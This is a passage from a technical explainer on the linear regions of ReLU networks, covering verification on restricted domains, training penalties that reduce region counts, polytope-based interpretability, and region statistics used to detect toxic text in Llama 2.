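An engineer can also use a polytope to describe how inputs depend on each other. The voltage controller from the seventh section has ten inputs that follow similar curves. Suppose each voltage lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the voltages at consecutive buses on the list differ by at most 0.02. The domain then has about a billionth of the volume of the box given by the 0.8 and 1.2 limits alone.

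On a small domain, many neurons can't switch between on and off. Two LPs, or the quicker bounds that verifiers use, can prove this for a given neuron. We can then replace the neuron by its weighted sum if it is always on, or by zero if it is always off. In the example network, if x1 is always at least 0.5, then ReLU(x1) is simply x1 and only two neurons remain.

A proof on a restricted domain applies only while the inputs stay in that domain, and records of past inputs are weak evidence that they will. An engineer can do better by proving that the domain is invariant. Another option is to check the inequalities that define the domain at every step while the system runs, and to switch to a simple backup controller if any fails. This check takes a single matrix product.

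This approach is much less useful for images. Jordan and colleagues restrict each pixel to values between 0 and 1, but almost all images in that domain look like noise. Nobody has a list of inequalities that describes the images a camera could take.

### Training for fewer cells

An engineer who can retrain the network can try to reduce the number of cells. A common technique adds a small multiple of the sum of all absolute weights to the training loss, which pushes many weights to zero. Jordan and colleagues trained the networks in the table this way, with a multiple of 0.002. If all of a neuron's incoming or outgoing weights become zero, we can remove the neuron.

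Sparsity alone may not be enough, because a neuron with only a few nonzero weights still divides the input space. Suppose the policy's 128 neurons were all in one layer and each had a single nonzero input weight. Their boundaries would form a grid with about 6.3 × 10¹² cells, which is about 4,000 times fewer than the 2.6 × 10¹⁶ for ordinary weights but still too many to list.

Penalising neurons that switch is more direct:

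1. For each neuron, compute a lower bound L and an upper bound U on its sum over the domain.
2. If L is negative and U is positive, the neuron may switch. Add the smaller of −L and U, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss.
3. Continue training, which now also pushes the range of each sum to one side of zero.
4. At the end, replace every neuron that can't switch by its weighted sum or by zero.

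If k neurons can still switch, the domain has at most 2ᵏ cells, or about a million for k = 20. Any map of a network trained with the penalty is exact, but it doesn't describe the network the engineer would have trained without it.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. The one-state controller from the first section has two neurons, which switch at −2 and 2. For x between −4 and 4, the best single affine law is −x/3, which is off by up to 1/3 for an action that ranges only from −1 to 1.

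Keeping one of the two neurons doesn't reduce this error. The resulting function has only one bend, so it is either convex or concave. If a concave function is always within e of the controller, it is at least 1 − e at x = −2 and at least −1 − e at x = 4. Since x = 2 is two-thirds of the way from −2 to 4, the function must be at least −1/3 − e there. It must also be at most −1 + e at that point, so e is at least 1/3. The same argument with the points −4, −2 and 2 gives the same bound for convex functions. For the voltage controller, however, a penalty would add almost no error, because that policy already acts as a single law almost all the time.

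Humayun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that hard tasks need many cells. They trained two identical networks, each six layers deep and 256 neurons wide, one to represent a simple outline and the other a convoluted one. The network for the convoluted outline had much finer cells. They also found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, which often improves accuracy) made the cells around test images denser in the classifier VGG11. The difference was smaller in the larger VGG16. Neither experiment measured how much a penalty would reduce performance.

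The number of cells also depends on the type of network. On the same plane through the space of MNIST digits, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 cells, while a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. A convolutional layer reuses each weight at many positions, so a similar number of parameters can produce many more neurons.

### Are cells too small to mean anything?

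Even an exact cell may be useless to a person if it is tiny. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) explains a network's behaviour at an input using the cell around it, so all inputs in a cell get the same explanation. The paper notes that some inputs must share a cell, because a network has finitely many activation patterns and there can be arbitrarily many inputs. But even a network with 128 neurons has far more possible patterns than there are real observations, so this argument doesn't imply that any two observations share a cell.

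Inputs to a large network probably don't share regions. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, expect almost every token of a text (a word or part of a word) to fall into a different region, even within a single layer of a language model. An explanation of one region would then usually apply to only one token.

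*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes studying groups of neighbouring cells with similar affine functions as an alternative to single neurons, which often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers look for meaning in directions instead, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But scaling up a layer's activations without changing their direction makes later neurons switch on or off, and this can change the predicted class.

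Crossing a facet usually switches one neuron, so neighbouring cells should have similar affine functions unless some weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues derive three predictions from this view and test them:

- **Groups of similar patterns should have one meaning.** They clustered activation patterns from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found clusters for "http" and "https" and for groups of patients in medical trials. Most clusters of the raw activations also had a single meaning, as did most of the directions they found with a standard method, so this result doesn't favour cells over directions.
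- **Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes.** This was true in the trained InceptionV1 but not in an untrained copy. The difference was small and grew towards the output. They divided the number of differing pattern entries by the distance between two activations, which misses any neuron that switches twice on the way.
- **The predicted class should change where boundaries are dense.** This was only partly true. When they scaled activations down, they found a dense layer of boundaries about halfway to zero. When they scaled activations up, the class often changed where boundaries were sparse.

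Black and colleagues say they are not sure the approach's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It replaces directions that are supposed to work everywhere with ones that work only locally, and they haven't found a way to split a group of cells into separate features. Much of the later research on this problem uses sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list.

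Neighbouring cells can also have very different functions, as in the folding example from the fifth section, where ten layers produce slopes of 1,024 and −1,024 in adjacent cells. A group of cells described by one law therefore needs a stated tolerance. For x between −4 and 4, the one-state controller stays within 1/3 of the law −x/3, so on that range one law covers all three of its cells. The difference between a ReLU network and an affine law is itself a ReLU network, so a verifier can prove such a tolerance on a box without listing the cells. The reader then gets one law, the box where it applies and its largest error.

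### Language models

InceptionV1 uses ReLU neurons, so its cells are exact linear regions. GPT-2 uses the smooth activation function GELU. Black and colleagues still recorded which of its neurons have positive sums, but the model isn't affine on the set of inputs that share a pattern. GELU never differs from ReLU by more than about 0.17, but later layers can amplify the difference. Black and colleagues list smooth activations and attention as open problems.

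The affine description is not exact for the feedforward layers of language models such as Llama 2, although Balestriero and colleagues claim it is. They argue that a smooth gated unit is a ReLU that is on with a certain probability, but this probability depends on the input, so the slope changes from point to point. Llama 2, one of the models they study, uses the activation function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This function equals 0, 0.73 and 1.76 at 0, 1 and 2, whereas an affine function with the same end values would equal 0.88 at 1. Llama 2 also multiplies the result by another weighted sum, which would make the layer quadratic even with ReLU.

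The regions are exact within one layer. The sums that go into the activation function are linear in the token's vector, so their signs divide the space of these vectors into polytopes. Balestriero and colleagues use this division to compute seven numbers per layer for each text. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and spread, across tokens, of how many neurons are on. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the tokens' distances to a region boundary. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, which gives 224 numbers per text.

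Simple classifiers were trained on these numbers to detect toxic text, and scored by the probability that they rank a random toxic text above a random harmless one. A linear classifier scored 99.2 per cent, while the best of six ready-made toxicity detectors scored 82.1 per cent. A different classifier using only the first three layers scored 94.7 per cent and took about 5 milliseconds per text.

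A classifier could score well on this test by detecting any sentence that is out of place. Balestriero and colleagues made many of the toxic examples by inserting a toxic sentence at a random place in an ordinary text, but they inserted nothing into the harmless texts. Their result on the Jigsaw competition avoids this problem because the competition uses real Wikipedia comments. They scored 99.88 per cent, compared with 98.85 for the best entry. But the competition dates from 2017, long before Llama 2, so much of the gain may come from the language model and not from its regions. Comparing the seven numbers with equally short summaries of the same model's ordinary activations would show how much of the gain comes from each.
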